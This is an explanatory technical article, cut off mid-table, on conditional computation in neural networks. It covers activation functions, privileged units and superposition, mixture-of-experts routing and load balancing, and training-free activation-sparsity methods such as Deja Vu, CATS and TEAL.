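# Conditional computation in neural networks: when activation changes the cost, and whether that creates privileged units

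## What does an activation cost in an ordinary network, and what is a privileged unit?

Conditional computation is a family of techniques in which a neural network runs only some of its parts, depending on the input. An ordinary network uses all its weights on every input, even when most of the intermediate results are zero. In the best-known kind of conditional network, the mixture-of-experts model, a small learned component sends each piece of text to only a few of many parallel subnetworks. Other methods skip individual neurons that would have contributed nothing.

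Engineers use these methods to save time, hardware and electricity. The methods also matter for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, because a network that runs in separate pieces seems to come already divided into parts. It is much less clear whether those are the right parts to study.

### The feed-forward layer

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and carries one vector per token through a stack of layers. Each layer reads this vector and adds its output to it. The Anthropic paper *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the vector the residual stream. Attention layers move information between tokens. Feed-forward layers, also called MLP layers, process each token separately. They hold about two thirds of a standard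 transformer's parameters, so they are the obvious place to try to reduce computation.

Without the optional bias terms, the plain feed-forward layer computes

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = f(xW_1)\,W_2$$

Here $x$ is the token's vector, $W_1$ maps it to a longer hidden vector (typically four times as long), $f$ is a nonlinear activation function that acts on each coordinate separately, and $W_2$ maps the result back to the original length. A neuron is one coordinate of the hidden vector after $f$.

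Three choices of $f$ matter here. ReLU is $\max(0, z)$, so every negative input becomes exactly zero. GELU is $z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. SiLU, also called Swish, is $z\,\sigma(z)$. *Three Decades of Activations* (2024) points out that this has the same form as GELU, with the logistic function $\sigma$ in place of $\Phi$. For an input of −3, ReLU returns 0, GELU about −0.004 and SiLU about −0.14. For very negative inputs, GELU and SiLU get close to zero without reaching it.

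*Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) derives GELU from a random switch that multiplies the input $z$ by one with probability $\Phi(z)$ and by zero otherwise. GELU is the average output of that switch. Averaging keeps the tendency to suppress low inputs but loses the exact zeros, which a method needs to skip work without changing the answer.

Most recent language models use a gated version of the layer, which Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, brought into the transformer:

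$$\mathrm{FFN}_{\text{gated}}(x) = \big(f(xW) \otimes xV\big)\,W_2$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. Engineers call the three matrices the gate, up and down projections, as in *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024). A neuron is now a coordinate of the product, so it is zero whenever the gate is zero, whatever the up projection gives. The layer is called SwiGLU when $f$ is SiLU and ReGLU when $f$ is ReLU.

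Shazeer trained all of these at equal size in a small encoder-decoder model and compared log-perplexity on held-out text, where lower is better. The plain layers scored 1.677 with ReLU, 1.679 with GELU and 1.683 with SiLU. The gated layers scored 1.645 with ReLU, 1.636 with SiLU and 1.633 with GELU. So the improvement came from the gate, and smoothness added little. The gap of about 0.01 between the gated ReLU and SiLU layers is roughly the size of the run-to-run variation Shazeer measured for some variants in shorter runs. These results come from one small model, but they give no sign that exact zeros reduce quality.

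The field adopted SwiGLU anyway; *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families among its adopters. Shazeer's only explanation for gating's success was "divine benevolence", and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood.

### What a zero costs

A plain layer with a model width of 4,096 and 16,384 neurons has two matrices, each with 4,096 × 16,384 weights, or about 67 million, for a total of about 134 million. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the layer performs about 268 million operations per token.

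That count doesn't depend on the activations. Suppose 95% of the neurons are zero for some token, leaving 819 active. The standard matrix multiplication still goes through all 134 million weights, and most of the second half is multiplying weights by zero and adding the results. *Exponentially Increasing the Capacity-to-Computation Ratio for Conditional Computation in Deep Learning* (2014) states that the ratio of parameters to computation in ordinary deep networks is essentially one, because each example uses every parameter, usually in a single multiply-add.

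Gating does not change this. A gated layer has three matrices instead of two, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons to two thirds to keep the comparison fair. In the example, that gives about 10,900 neurons and the same 134 million weights.

The waste is easy to see if one writes the layer's output as a sum over neurons:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i h_i\, w_i$$

where $h_i$ is the value of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ is the matching row of $W_2$. A neuron at zero adds nothing, so a program can leave out its row and get the same answer. The catch is that computing $h_i$ takes a column of $W_1$. A program that finds the zeros by running the first matrix in full can save only on the second, and in the example the bill falls from 268 million operations to about 141 million. To get down to 5% of the original, about 13 million, it has to know which neurons will be zero before it computes them, and that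 knowledge has a cost of its own.

Operations are also only one of three costs.

- **Arithmetic** is the count of multiplications and additions, and it is the figure that papers report most often.
- **Memory traffic** is the volume of weights that the chip has to fetch before it can multiply anything. At 16 bits per weight, the example layer occupies about 268 megabytes. A model that produces one token at a time for one user fetches all of that for each token. If it processes 64 tokens together, one fetch can serve all 64: the arithmetic per token stays the same and the weight traffic per token falls 64-fold.
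- **Energy** is the electricity that goes into both, plus whatever the hardware draws while it waits.

A network's arithmetic, memory traffic, running time and energy use can change separately. If a chip detects a zero and skips the multiplication after it has already fetched the weight, it saves arithmetic but no memory traffic. If fetching weights was the bottleneck, the network runs no faster. A method that "halves the compute" may therefore not halve the running time or the energy use.

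### Skipping for one input, and removing for all

Pruning also leaves out weights, but it removes the same ones for every input. Scardapane, Baiocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional computation in neural networks*, class it with distillation, the training of a smaller network to imitate a larger one, because both replace a fixed network with a smaller fixed network. Conditional computation keeps the whole network and lets the input determine which part runs. It may process only some of the tokens, run only some of the components within a layer, or run only some of the layers. The methods that matter for neurons and experts select components within a layer.

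Pruning 95% of the 16,384 neurons in the example layer leaves the same 819 for every token. Conditional computation can use a different 819 for each token, but all the weights must remain stored because the next token may use those that the current one does not.

Dropout, a training technique that switches off random neurons, is related to conditional computation. *Conditional Computation in Neural Networks for faster models* (2015) calls it "unconditional" computation because the choice of neurons doesn't depend on the input, and predicts that it will produce less specialisation for that reason. In the paper's example of conditional computation, a network given an input that looks like a car computes only the units that detect vehicles.

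The architecture is older than the concern with how much computation it uses, and its original attraction was the division of labour. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991) trained systems of many separate networks, each of which learned to handle a subset of the training cases. On a vowel discrimination task, the procedure split the problem into subtasks that very simple networks could solve. In *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, Nowlan and Hinton then compared the design with a single network on vowel recognition and again reported interesting decompositions of the task.

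In *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013), Yoshua Bengio considered the idea as a way to reduce computation. He observed that language models already had one layer that needed little computation, the table of word vectors, where a sentence uses only the entries for the words it contains. This works because the input is extremely sparse. He asked how to get the same effect in the rest of the network, and noted that the existing method of training mixtures with hard choices made sense only when the choice was made at the output layer.

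A few months later, *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) proposed small gating units that turn off large chunks of a network. The gates had to output exactly 0 most of the time, because a small nonzero output saves no computation. Such gates are hard to train. Training adjusts each weight according to how a slight change in it would affect the error, but a slight change to the input of an on/off switch usually has no effect, so the training signal vanishes. The paper compared four ways around this. The crudest, the straight-through estimator, copies the signal across the switch as if the switch were not there.

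Bengio and his co-authors also noticed that a unit that is nearly always off can "die", because it rarely receives a training signal that could turn it on again. To address this, they nudged each unit's bias until the unit was active for a target share of the time. Mixture-of-experts layers, whose routers send each token to a few experts, have a similar problem.

### Privileged bases and privileged units

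A layer's activations form a vector, which can be described using any set of coordinate axes, called a basis. Elhage and colleagues (2021) call a basis privileged when some aspect of the architecture encourages the network's features to line up with the axes. A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is Python code".

Their main example is the activation function. ReLU acts on each coordinate of the hidden vector separately, which distinguishes those coordinates from any other set of axes. No such function acts on the residual stream, so one could rotate it, along with every matrix connected to it, without changing the model's behaviour. In a transformer, they count only the tokens, attention patterns and feed-forward activations as having privileged bases.

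In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Neel Nanda, who co-wrote that paper, says one should be able to predict a privileged basis from the architecture alone, before looking at any trained weights. Finding meaningful directions in a trained network with a statistical method does not make them privileged. Nanda also treats privilege as a matter of degree. The residual stream illustrates why, because training can privilege axes that the architecture treats equally. In theory its coordinates are arbitrary, but Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, investigated evidence that in practice they are not. They provisionally attributed this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales its updates one coordinate at a time.

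A privileged unit is a neuron, or a group of neurons such as an expert, that the network's structure singles out. This stretches the idea of a privileged basis somewhat, because a basis consists of single axes, while a router that selects an expert singles out a whole block of them.

### Superposition and polysemanticity

Privileged axes make features more likely to align with neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies superposition, which works against this alignment. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

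Their demonstration uses a very small network. It receives a list of features $x$, squeezes them into fewer dimensions with a matrix $W$, and tries to recover them:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}Wx + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction that represents one feature. When the network has two dimensions for five features, and all five are usually present in the input, it stores the two most important features at right angles and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it stores four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each feature is absent 90% of the time, it stores all five, as a pentagon.

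When five features are represented by unit-length directions in a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active at strength 1, its two neighbours get false readings of about 0.31 and the other two get about −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a slightly negative bias $b$ can remove the small positive ones. This works as long as features are rare enough that few are active together. When many are active, the errors add up and the network can no longer tell the combinations apart. Without the ReLU, superposition did not appear.

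A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Superposition among neurons leads to polysemanticity, because when there are more features than neurons, some neuron has to respond to at least two. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose two neurons represent two unrelated features, one in the direction (1, 0.5) and the other in the direction (0.5, 1). Both neurons respond to both features, yet there are only as many features as dimensions, and one can recover each feature exactly. A polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence of superposition on its own.

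The 2022 paper acknowledges that it is uncertain how far toy results carry over to large models. Interference remains a concern, however. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call a related kind of interference, between weights, a central issue for anyone who wants to explain a whole model rather than only its behaviour on single examples.

### Three claims about a unit

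People who call a neuron or an expert "meaningful" may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

A unit is **privileged** if the network's structure singles it out. One can usually check this by reading the equations, and a unit can be privileged in an untrained network with random weights.

**Alignment** is the claim that learned features coincide with the unit. In the strict form that *Toy Models of Superposition* gives for neurons, every feature's direction must lie along a single axis. Testing this requires a trained model. According to the 2022 paper, a privileged basis is necessary for the question of alignment to make sense, but does not guarantee alignment.

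**Meaning** is the claim that a person can state the one thing the unit responds to. It does not follow from alignment, because a neuron may respond only to a real regularity that nobody has a concept for. The 2022 paper gives the hypothetical example of a protein-folding model that detects a chemical structure unknown to its makers. Meaning also does not require privilege, since word vectors contain a recognisable gender direction that lies along no special axis.

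Feed-forward neurons in language models are privileged because of their activation function, but they can still be hard to interpret. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues expected this privilege to make the neurons easier to interpret. They found them hard to interpret anyway, apart from some about 5% of the way through the model that often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. By contrast, a vision network such as InceptionV1 has many neurons that clearly detect curves at particular angles.

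A June 2022 entry on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports that using a different activation function, the softmax linear unit, raised the share of neurons that appear to match human-understandable concepts. This evidence relies on human judgments of meaning, and a neuron that seems clear to a person can also carry weaker features that the person has missed.

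## How does a mixture-of-experts layer choose what to compute?

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the feed-forward layer in a transformer. Its experts are feed-forward networks, and its router picks a few of them for each token.

The modern form of the layer dates from 2017, when Shazeer and colleagues published *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*. *Optimizing MoE Routers* (Harvey, Weale and Yilmaz, 2025) describes the typical router in that design as a single linear map followed by a softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive shares that add up to one. The Switch Transformer of Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer later sent each token to only one expert. Most current models choose several experts per token, but a linear map is still the standard router, according to *MoRE* (Wong, Goel and Boix-Adserà, 2026).

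### One token, step by step

Suppose the layer has $N$ experts and selects $k$ of them. The router stores one vector $e_i$ for each expert, as long as the token's own vector $x$, and scores each expert by a dot product:

$$s_i = x \cdot e_i$$

A softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(s_j)}$$

The layer keeps the set $T$ of the $k$ experts with the highest scores and rescales their probabilities so that they again add up to one. All the other experts get a weight of exactly zero:

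$$g_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in T} p_j} \ \text{ for } i \in T, \qquad g_i = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

Only then do the selected experts run. The layer's output is the weighted sum of what they produce, and the transformer adds it to the residual stream:

$$y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i\, E_i(x)$$

Take four experts, $k = 2$, and a token whose vector has only two coordinates, $x = (1, 2)$. Let the router's vectors be $(2, 0)$, $(-1, 1)$, $(1, -0.5)$ and $(1, -1)$. The scores are then 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the softmax gives probabilities of 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032. Experts 1 and 2 win. Rescaled, their weights are 0.731 and 0.269. If expert 1 returns $(1, -1)$ and expert 2 returns $(3, 1)$, the output is

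$$y = 0.731 \times (1, -1) + 0.269 \times (3, 1) \approx (1.54, -0.46)$$

Experts 3 and 4 never ran. The router scored them without computing anything inside them, so the design avoids the computation needed to find out which individual neurons are zero.

Implementations differ in small ways. Wong and colleagues write the router as a softmax over the $k$ largest scores alone, which gives the same weights as rescaling afterwards. Others replace the softmax with a logistic function that maps each score separately to a number between 0 and 1, so the results need not add up to one. In the example, experts 1 and 2 would get 0.88 and 0.73.

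The router chooses again at every mixture-of-experts layer, and each layer has its own experts, so expert 5 in one layer has no connection with expert 5 in the next. The router learns its vectors together with the rest of the network, and nobody assigns the experts their subjects. A designer could instead distribute tokens by a fixed rule, such as a hash function, but Wong and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which fixed assignment did worse than learned routing at scale.

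### Why routers collapse onto a few experts

Top-k selection is another on/off switch that passes back no training signal, but the router learns anyway, because the weights $g_i$ change smoothly. If expert 1's output would have reduced the error more than expert 2's, training raises the first score relative to the second. (With $k = 1$ the rescaled weight is always 1, whatever the score, so a design that picks a single expert has to keep the original probability as the weight if the router is to learn from it.)

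Experts 3 and 4 get no such signal from this token because they contributed nothing to the output. Expert 1 gets better at handling similar tokens, which makes it an even better choice for them next time. A small accidental lead at the start of training can therefore grow until the router sends nearly everything to a few experts. Bengio and his co-authors saw the same problem in gating units that are nearly always off.

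*Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) distinguishes this routing collapse, which leaves most experts undertrained, from a hardware problem. Large models spread their experts over many chips, and if one chip holds a heavily used expert, the others have to wait for it. Collapse also wastes storage capacity because, as Wong and colleagues point out, an overloaded expert receives more facts than it can memorise while a rarely used one leaves its parameters unused.

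### The auxiliary loss

The usual remedy, which both the Switch Transformer and Google's earlier GShard model used, adds a penalty for imbalance to the quantity that training minimises. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, write it, for a sequence of $L$ tokens, as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{balance}} = \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

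Here $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives expert $i$, and $f_i$ is the number of tokens that select the expert, divided by $kL/N$, the number it would get if selections were spread evenly across experts. The constant $\alpha$ sets the penalty's strength.

If every token in a sequence had the same router probabilities as the one in the example, experts 1 and 2 would each get twice their fair share of tokens and the others would get none. The sum would be 2 × 0.644 + 2 × 0.237, or about 1.76, compared with 1 under perfect balance. The counts $f_i$ change in whole-token steps and have no useful gradient, so the gradient of the sum passes only through the probabilities. In effect, each $f_i$ is a fixed multiplier that pushes an expert's probability down harder the more tokens the expert receives.

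This push does not depend on whether expert 1 was the best choice for these tokens, so the penalty can work against the model's main task. Wang and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.01. Routing collapsed at small values, while large values kept the load even but noticeably worsened the model's predictions. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) attributes the harm to cases where the balancing signal conflicts with specialisation.

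### Balancing with a bias instead

Wang and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company DeepSeek, proposed a method that leaves the training objective alone. Each expert gets a bias $b_i$, which starts at zero. The router selects the $k$ experts with the highest values of $s_i + b_i$, where $s_i$ is now the score after the logistic function, but it still weights their outputs by $s_i$ alone. After every batch, a simple rule compares the number of tokens each expert received, $c_i$, with the average $\bar{c}$:

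$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + u \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\bar{c} - c_i)$$

After each batch, the training procedure lowers the bias of overloaded experts by a fixed step $u$ and raises the bias of underloaded ones by the same amount, without using a gradient. The preferred step size was 0.001. In the example, the logistic scores of experts 2 and 3 are 0.731 and 0.5. If expert 2 is overloaded and expert 3 is idle, the gap between their biased scores shrinks by 0.002 per batch, and the token switches to expert 3 after 116 batches, provided that the original scores have not changed. Expert 3's output then gets a weight of 0.5, because the bias affects only which experts are chosen.

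The tests compared the bias method with an auxiliary loss of strength 0.001. They measured imbalance as the excess load on the busiest expert, so a value of 0.72 means that it handles 72% more tokens than an even share. In a model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, the excess was 0.72 with the auxiliary loss and 0.04 with the bias method. In a model with 3 billion parameters, trained on 200 billion tokens, the bias method cut it from 0.52 to 0.04. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, also fell, from 9.56 to 9.50 in the smaller model and from 7.97 to 7.92 in the larger.

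The bias rule greatly improves balance, but its improvement in prediction is much less impressive, since variants of the rule, such as multiplying the scores by a bias instead of adding one, ranged from 9.50 to 9.54. The method adds almost no computation, and *Binary-Integer-Programming Based Algorithm for Expert Load Balancing in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2025) reports its use in a far larger model, DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters.

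### Many small experts, and some that always run

Early large models of this kind had few, wide experts. Mixtral 8x22B, released by Mistral AI in 2024, has eight per layer and selects two, so there are 28 possible pairs. Splitting each expert into four narrower ones and selecting eight of the resulting 32 leaves the amount of computation in the experts unchanged but allows about 10.5 million combinations. DeepSeek-V3, which selects eight of 256 experts, allows about 410 trillion. More combinations let the router tailor the network more closely to each token.

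There is some evidence that this helps. Wong and colleagues report that Krajewski and colleagues (2024) found small experts better than large ones for a fixed training budget, and that a 2026 study by Li and colleagues confirmed this in extensive experiments. Wong and colleagues also cite a finding that how much a mixture-of-experts model can memorise depends on its total number of parameters, not on how many it uses per token. This is a reason to have many experts, whatever their size.

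The router limits this because it has to score every expert, including those it rejects. Scoring takes little computation in DeepSeek-V3. Each expert has three matrices of 7,168 × 2,048 weights, about 44 million in all, so eight experts use 352 million weights per token, and the router adds fewer than 2 million. But with thousands of very narrow experts, scoring can take more computation than running the selected ones. Wong and colleagues therefore split the router's matrix into two thin ones. The first compresses the token to a short vector, and the second scores the experts from that vector.

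They tested the idea on an artificial phone book of five-letter names and eight-digit numbers. With the same arithmetic per token, their layer could hold 768 experts instead of 32, and the model memorised 1.2 million entries instead of 200,000. The gain on ordinary text was slight. In a short run on a billion tokens, 1,792 experts with the compressed router reached a perplexity of 24.13, compared with 24.26 for 256 experts with the standard router. Training also took about a quarter longer, despite the equal arithmetic.

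The DeepSeekMoE architecture, which Wang and colleagues used for their tests, combines small experts with shared experts. A shared expert runs for every token and the router has no say in it:

$$y = \sum_{j \in \text{shared}} E_j(x) + \sum_{i \in T} g_i\, E_i(x)$$

Shared experts are meant to handle computation that is useful for nearly every token, such as basic grammar, which each routed expert would otherwise have to learn separately. Because a shared expert runs on every token, it is effectively an ordinary feed-forward layer, and none of its computation is conditional.

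### Total and active parameters

Developers usually describe a mixture-of-experts model by two sizes, the total number of parameters and the number active for each token. Some put both in the name. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has about 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) defines routing sparsity as the number of experts selected divided by the number available, and reports a value of about 0.06 for this model.

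The table shows other models. The figures for Mistral Small 4 come from Mistral AI's model card, *Mistral-Small-4-119B-2603*. Wong and colleagues compiled the rest from the developers' reports. The last two columns are ratios of these figures.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Experts selected per layer | Routing sparsity | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B (2024) | 141 billion | 39 billion | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 27.7% |
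| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 8 of 256 | 0.031 | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (2025) | 235 billion | 22 billion | 8 of 128 | 0.063 | 9.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (2025) | 400 billion | 17 billion | 1 of 128 | 0.008 | 4.3% |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | 8 of 384 | 0.021 | 3.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 4 of 128 | 0.031 | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B (2025) | 80 billion | 3 billion | 10 of 512 | 0.020 | 3.8% |
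| Mistral Small 4 (2026) | 119 billion | 6.5 billion | 4 of 128 | 0.031 | 5.5% |

The active share is always larger than the routing sparsity, because attention layers, word vectors and any shared experts run for every token. Mistral Small 4, for example, has one shared expert in addition to the four the router selects, according to vLLM's guide to running the model, *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603*.

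Mistral's largest models show the same proportions. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) gives Mistral Large 3 a total of 675 billion parameters, with 41 billion (6.1%) active. Mistral released a preview of its successor, Mistral Large 4, on 6 October 2026. Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas para rivalizar com EUA* (2026), citing the company's technical documentation, reports that the model has 1.05 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active. Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*, written after Mistral had published the weights, gives 52 billion active parameters, and both counts are about 5% of the total.

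### When the amount of computation varies

In all the models in the table, the router selects a fixed number of experts, so the input determines which experts run but not how many. If the router selects $k$ of $N$ experts, each with $m$ neurons, a layer without shared experts uses $3kdm$ expert weights and $Nd$ router weights for a token of width $d$. These counts are the same for every token, so every token takes the same amount of computation. Load balancing doesn't change this, since it only moves tokens from one expert to another.

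Scardapane and colleagues distinguish selection methods by whether the number of parts to keep is known in advance or determined from the input. Expert-choice routing, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2022, falls between the two. Each expert picks the tokens that score highest for it, up to a fixed number, instead of each token picking its experts. With four tokens, four experts and two places per expert, there are eight places. One token might get four of them, another two, and the remaining two tokens one each. The amount of computation varies by token but is fixed for the whole batch, and every expert processes the same number of tokens.

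The trouble is that a language model must predict each token from the earlier ones only. Under expert choice, whether a token wins a place can depend on tokens that come after it, so the assignment carries information about the text that the model is supposed to predict. Wang and colleagues calculated how much. If the router selects an average of $k$ experts per token and $R = k/N$, the assignment in one layer can reveal more than

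$$k \log_2 \frac{1 - R}{R}$$

bits per token. With 16 experts and an average of two per token, that is 5.6 bits per layer, and nine layers make about 50. Fifteen bits are enough to identify one token in a vocabulary of 32,000. The bound says how much information the assignments could carry, and a trained model need not exploit all of it. But even a model that exploited none would face a practical difficulty when it writes text one token at a time, because the later tokens that should compete for places don't exist yet.

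Threshold routing avoids both problems by handling each token separately and running every expert whose score exceeds a fixed value. With the logistic scores from the example, 0.88, 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27, a threshold of 0.6 selects two experts and a threshold of 0.4 selects three. A different token might have only one expert above the threshold, or none. However, the designer no longer controls the total number of experts that run. If training pushes all the scores up, every expert runs and the saving in computation disappears, so the method needs some other way to keep the average number down.

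Top-p routing uses the softmax probabilities instead. It adds experts from most to least probable until their sum reaches a target $p$. In the example, a target of 0.6 selects only expert 1, which has a probability of 0.644, while a target of 0.7 selects experts 1 and 2. If the router gave each expert 0.25, a target of 0.7 would select three. The amount of computation therefore depends on how evenly the router spreads its probability. This may correlate with how difficult the token is, but a token can be hard to process and still clearly belong to one expert.

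A layer can keep $k$ fixed and still vary the computation per token if its pool includes zero-computation experts, which return either zero or their input unchanged. Suppose the layer in the example has two of these in addition to its four ordinary experts. The router still selects two experts for each token, but the token may now use two ordinary experts, one or none. The balancing methods described above still apply, and they also set the average amount of computation: if all six experts are selected equally often, a token uses 1.33 ordinary experts on average. A designer can raise or lower this average by aiming for a different share of zero-computation experts, while the router determines which tokens get the ordinary ones.

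## How can a model trained without experts skip its inactive neurons?

In a mixture-of-experts layer, the router picks the experts before any of them runs. An ordinary feed-forward layer has no router, so the program running it has to work out which neurons to skip. The layer's output is a sum of terms $h_i w_i$, one for each neuron, and the program can skip the terms where $h_i$ is zero. But computing every $h_i$ to find the zeros is already half the layer's work.

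The table applies this to the earlier example, a plain layer with a width of 4,096 and 16,384 neurons, 5% of them active. A predictor here is a small two-layer network that uses the token's vector to predict which neurons will be active. The figures are calculated as if its predictions were always correct.

| Method | Weights used per token | Share of the full layer |
|---|---|---|
| Compute everything | 134 million | 100% |
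| Compute $W_1$ in full, skip in $W_2$ | 70 million | 52% |
| Predictor with 1,024 hidden units | 28 million | 21% |
| Predictor with 256 hidden units | 12 million | 9% |
| Perfect predictor that costs nothing | 7 million | 5% |

In a gated layer, a program can identify the inactive neurons from the gate's output, without a predictor. It can compute the gate matrix in full and then skip 95% of the other two matrices, which leaves about 37% of the work.

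Real predictors make mistakes. If a predictor marks an inactive neuron as active, the program does some needless work but the output is still correct. If it misses an active neuron, the output loses that neuron's term.

### Deja Vu

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Deja Vu*, first measured how much of a large model a single input needs. They ran each input twice through models from Meta's OPT family, which have up to 175 billion parameters. In the first pass they recorded which neurons and attention heads (the parts of an attention layer that work in parallel) produced large outputs, and in the second they used only those. The two passes gave similar results, although the second left out up to 95% of the neurons and 80% of the heads for a given token. By the paper's estimate, this amounts to about 85% of the parameters, and leaving them out could in principle make the model seven times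 faster.

Different inputs used different heads, so pruning the model permanently would not have worked. The word alone was also a poor basis for choosing which parts to run. When the researchers used only each token's original word vector, without its context, accuracy fell even at 50% sparsity.

The two-pass test saves no computation because its first pass runs the full model. To save work, the program has to find the neurons whose input weights have a large dot product with the token's vector, which is a nearest-neighbour search. Standard search software took at least 4 milliseconds, while the layer itself took 0.2 milliseconds. Liu, Wang and colleagues therefore trained a small two-layer predictor for each feed-forward layer, using the full model's activations on 500 text samples. The predictors were over 99% accurate in the early layers and about 93% accurate in the last ones.

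Even a fast predictor causes a delay if the layer has to wait for it. Deja Vu avoids this by predicting a layer's active neurons from the input of an earlier layer, while the chip is still computing that earlier layer. This works because the residual stream changes little from one layer to the next. In OPT-175B, its cosine similarity between consecutive layers is about 0.99 (1 would mean the same direction).

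When predictors replaced the two-pass test, average accuracy held steady up to about 75% sparsity. At that level, OPT-175B generated text for a single user 1.8 to 2 times as fast as with FasterTransformer, Nvidia's optimised software. It was also 4.8 to 6 times as fast as with Hugging Face's implementation, but FasterTransformer was already about three times as fast as Hugging Face's without skipping anything. The sevenfold speedup was unattainable on this hardware because communication between the eight chips took about 15% of the time. The researchers estimated that this limited the speedup to about six times, even if the program skipped every layer.

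These results depend heavily on the activation function. Unlike OPT, BLOOM does not use ReLU. Liu, Wang and colleagues skipped only 30% of BLOOM's neurons, and they attributed the lower figure to its activation function.

They also depend on the kind of task. The original evaluation used next-word prediction and questions with short answers. Serbin, Koshkin and colleagues (2026), in *SVDP*, later trained Deja Vu's predictors for a 7-billion-parameter ReLU model and also tested it on longer outputs. With the predictors, the model's score on easy science questions only fell from 75.4% to 75.2%, but the share of programming problems it solved fell from 17.7% to 2.4%. Serbin and colleagues were comparing Deja Vu with their own method, on a model Deja Vu was not designed for. The contrast is still plausible, because one wrong token can ruin a program, and a long answer gives the predictors many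 more chances to cause one.

### Thresholds instead of predictors

Skipping a neuron doesn't change the output if the neuron's value is zero. Most recent models use SwiGLU, whose neurons are almost never zero, so skipping one changes the output slightly. A model can still skip neurons with small values, but there is no natural cutoff for what counts as small.

*CATS* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses a fixed threshold for each layer to decide which neurons to skip. Lee and colleagues run 500 text samples through the model, record the size of the gate's outputs after SiLU, and choose the threshold so that the desired share falls below it. At run time, the program computes the full gate projection, sets the small values to zero, and reads only the parts of the up and down projections that correspond to the remaining values. Lee and colleagues compare the gate to a router and the individual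 neurons to experts.

In their example, 70% sparsity corresponds to a threshold of about 0.15 on the activation's absolute value. A neuron with a gate input of 0.2 is skipped because SiLU turns 0.2 into 0.11, while a neuron with a gate input of −1 is kept because SiLU turns −1 into −0.27. ReLU would keep the first neuron and set the second to zero. This is one reason replacing SiLU with ReLU damages a trained model unless it gets further training.

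Without further training, Mistral-7B averaged 69.9% on eight tasks. With CATS, it averaged 68.9% at 50% sparsity, 67.1% at 70% and 43.7% at 90%. Computing the gate limits the saving, so a feed-forward layer at 50% sparsity still needs two thirds of its weights. The attention layers need all of theirs. At 50% sparsity, Mistral-7B generated text about 21% faster and Llama-2-7B about 18% faster.

*Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues, 2024) presents TEAL, a method that avoids the problem of prediction in a different way. TEAL applies the threshold to the input of each matrix, which the program already has when it starts to read the weights. Each coordinate of the input multiplies its own set of weights, so the program can skip reading those weights if the coordinate is close to zero. This works for all seven matrices in a transformer block,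 including the four in the attention layer. However, only the down projection takes neurons as its input. The gate and up projections take the residual stream, so TEAL skips coordinates of that stream there.

The thresholds are set by a search that starts with nothing skipped and repeatedly raises the sparsity of whichever matrix can be made sparser with the least error in the block's output. For Llama-3-8B, this takes less than an hour on one GPU. Of the three feed-forward matrices, the down projection usually ends up with the highest sparsity and the up projection with the lowest.

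The next table gives results for Llama-3-8B. Sparsity here is the share of weights skipped across all transformer blocks, and the task score is an average over six benchmarks. All figures come from Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues, who tested CATS as a competitor.

| Sparsity across the model | Perplexity, TEAL | Perplexity, CATS | Task score, TEAL | Task score, CATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.87 | 5.87 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
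| 25% | 5.94 | 6.78 | 67.7 | 64.2 |
| 40% | 6.21 | about 76,000 | 66.2 | not reported |
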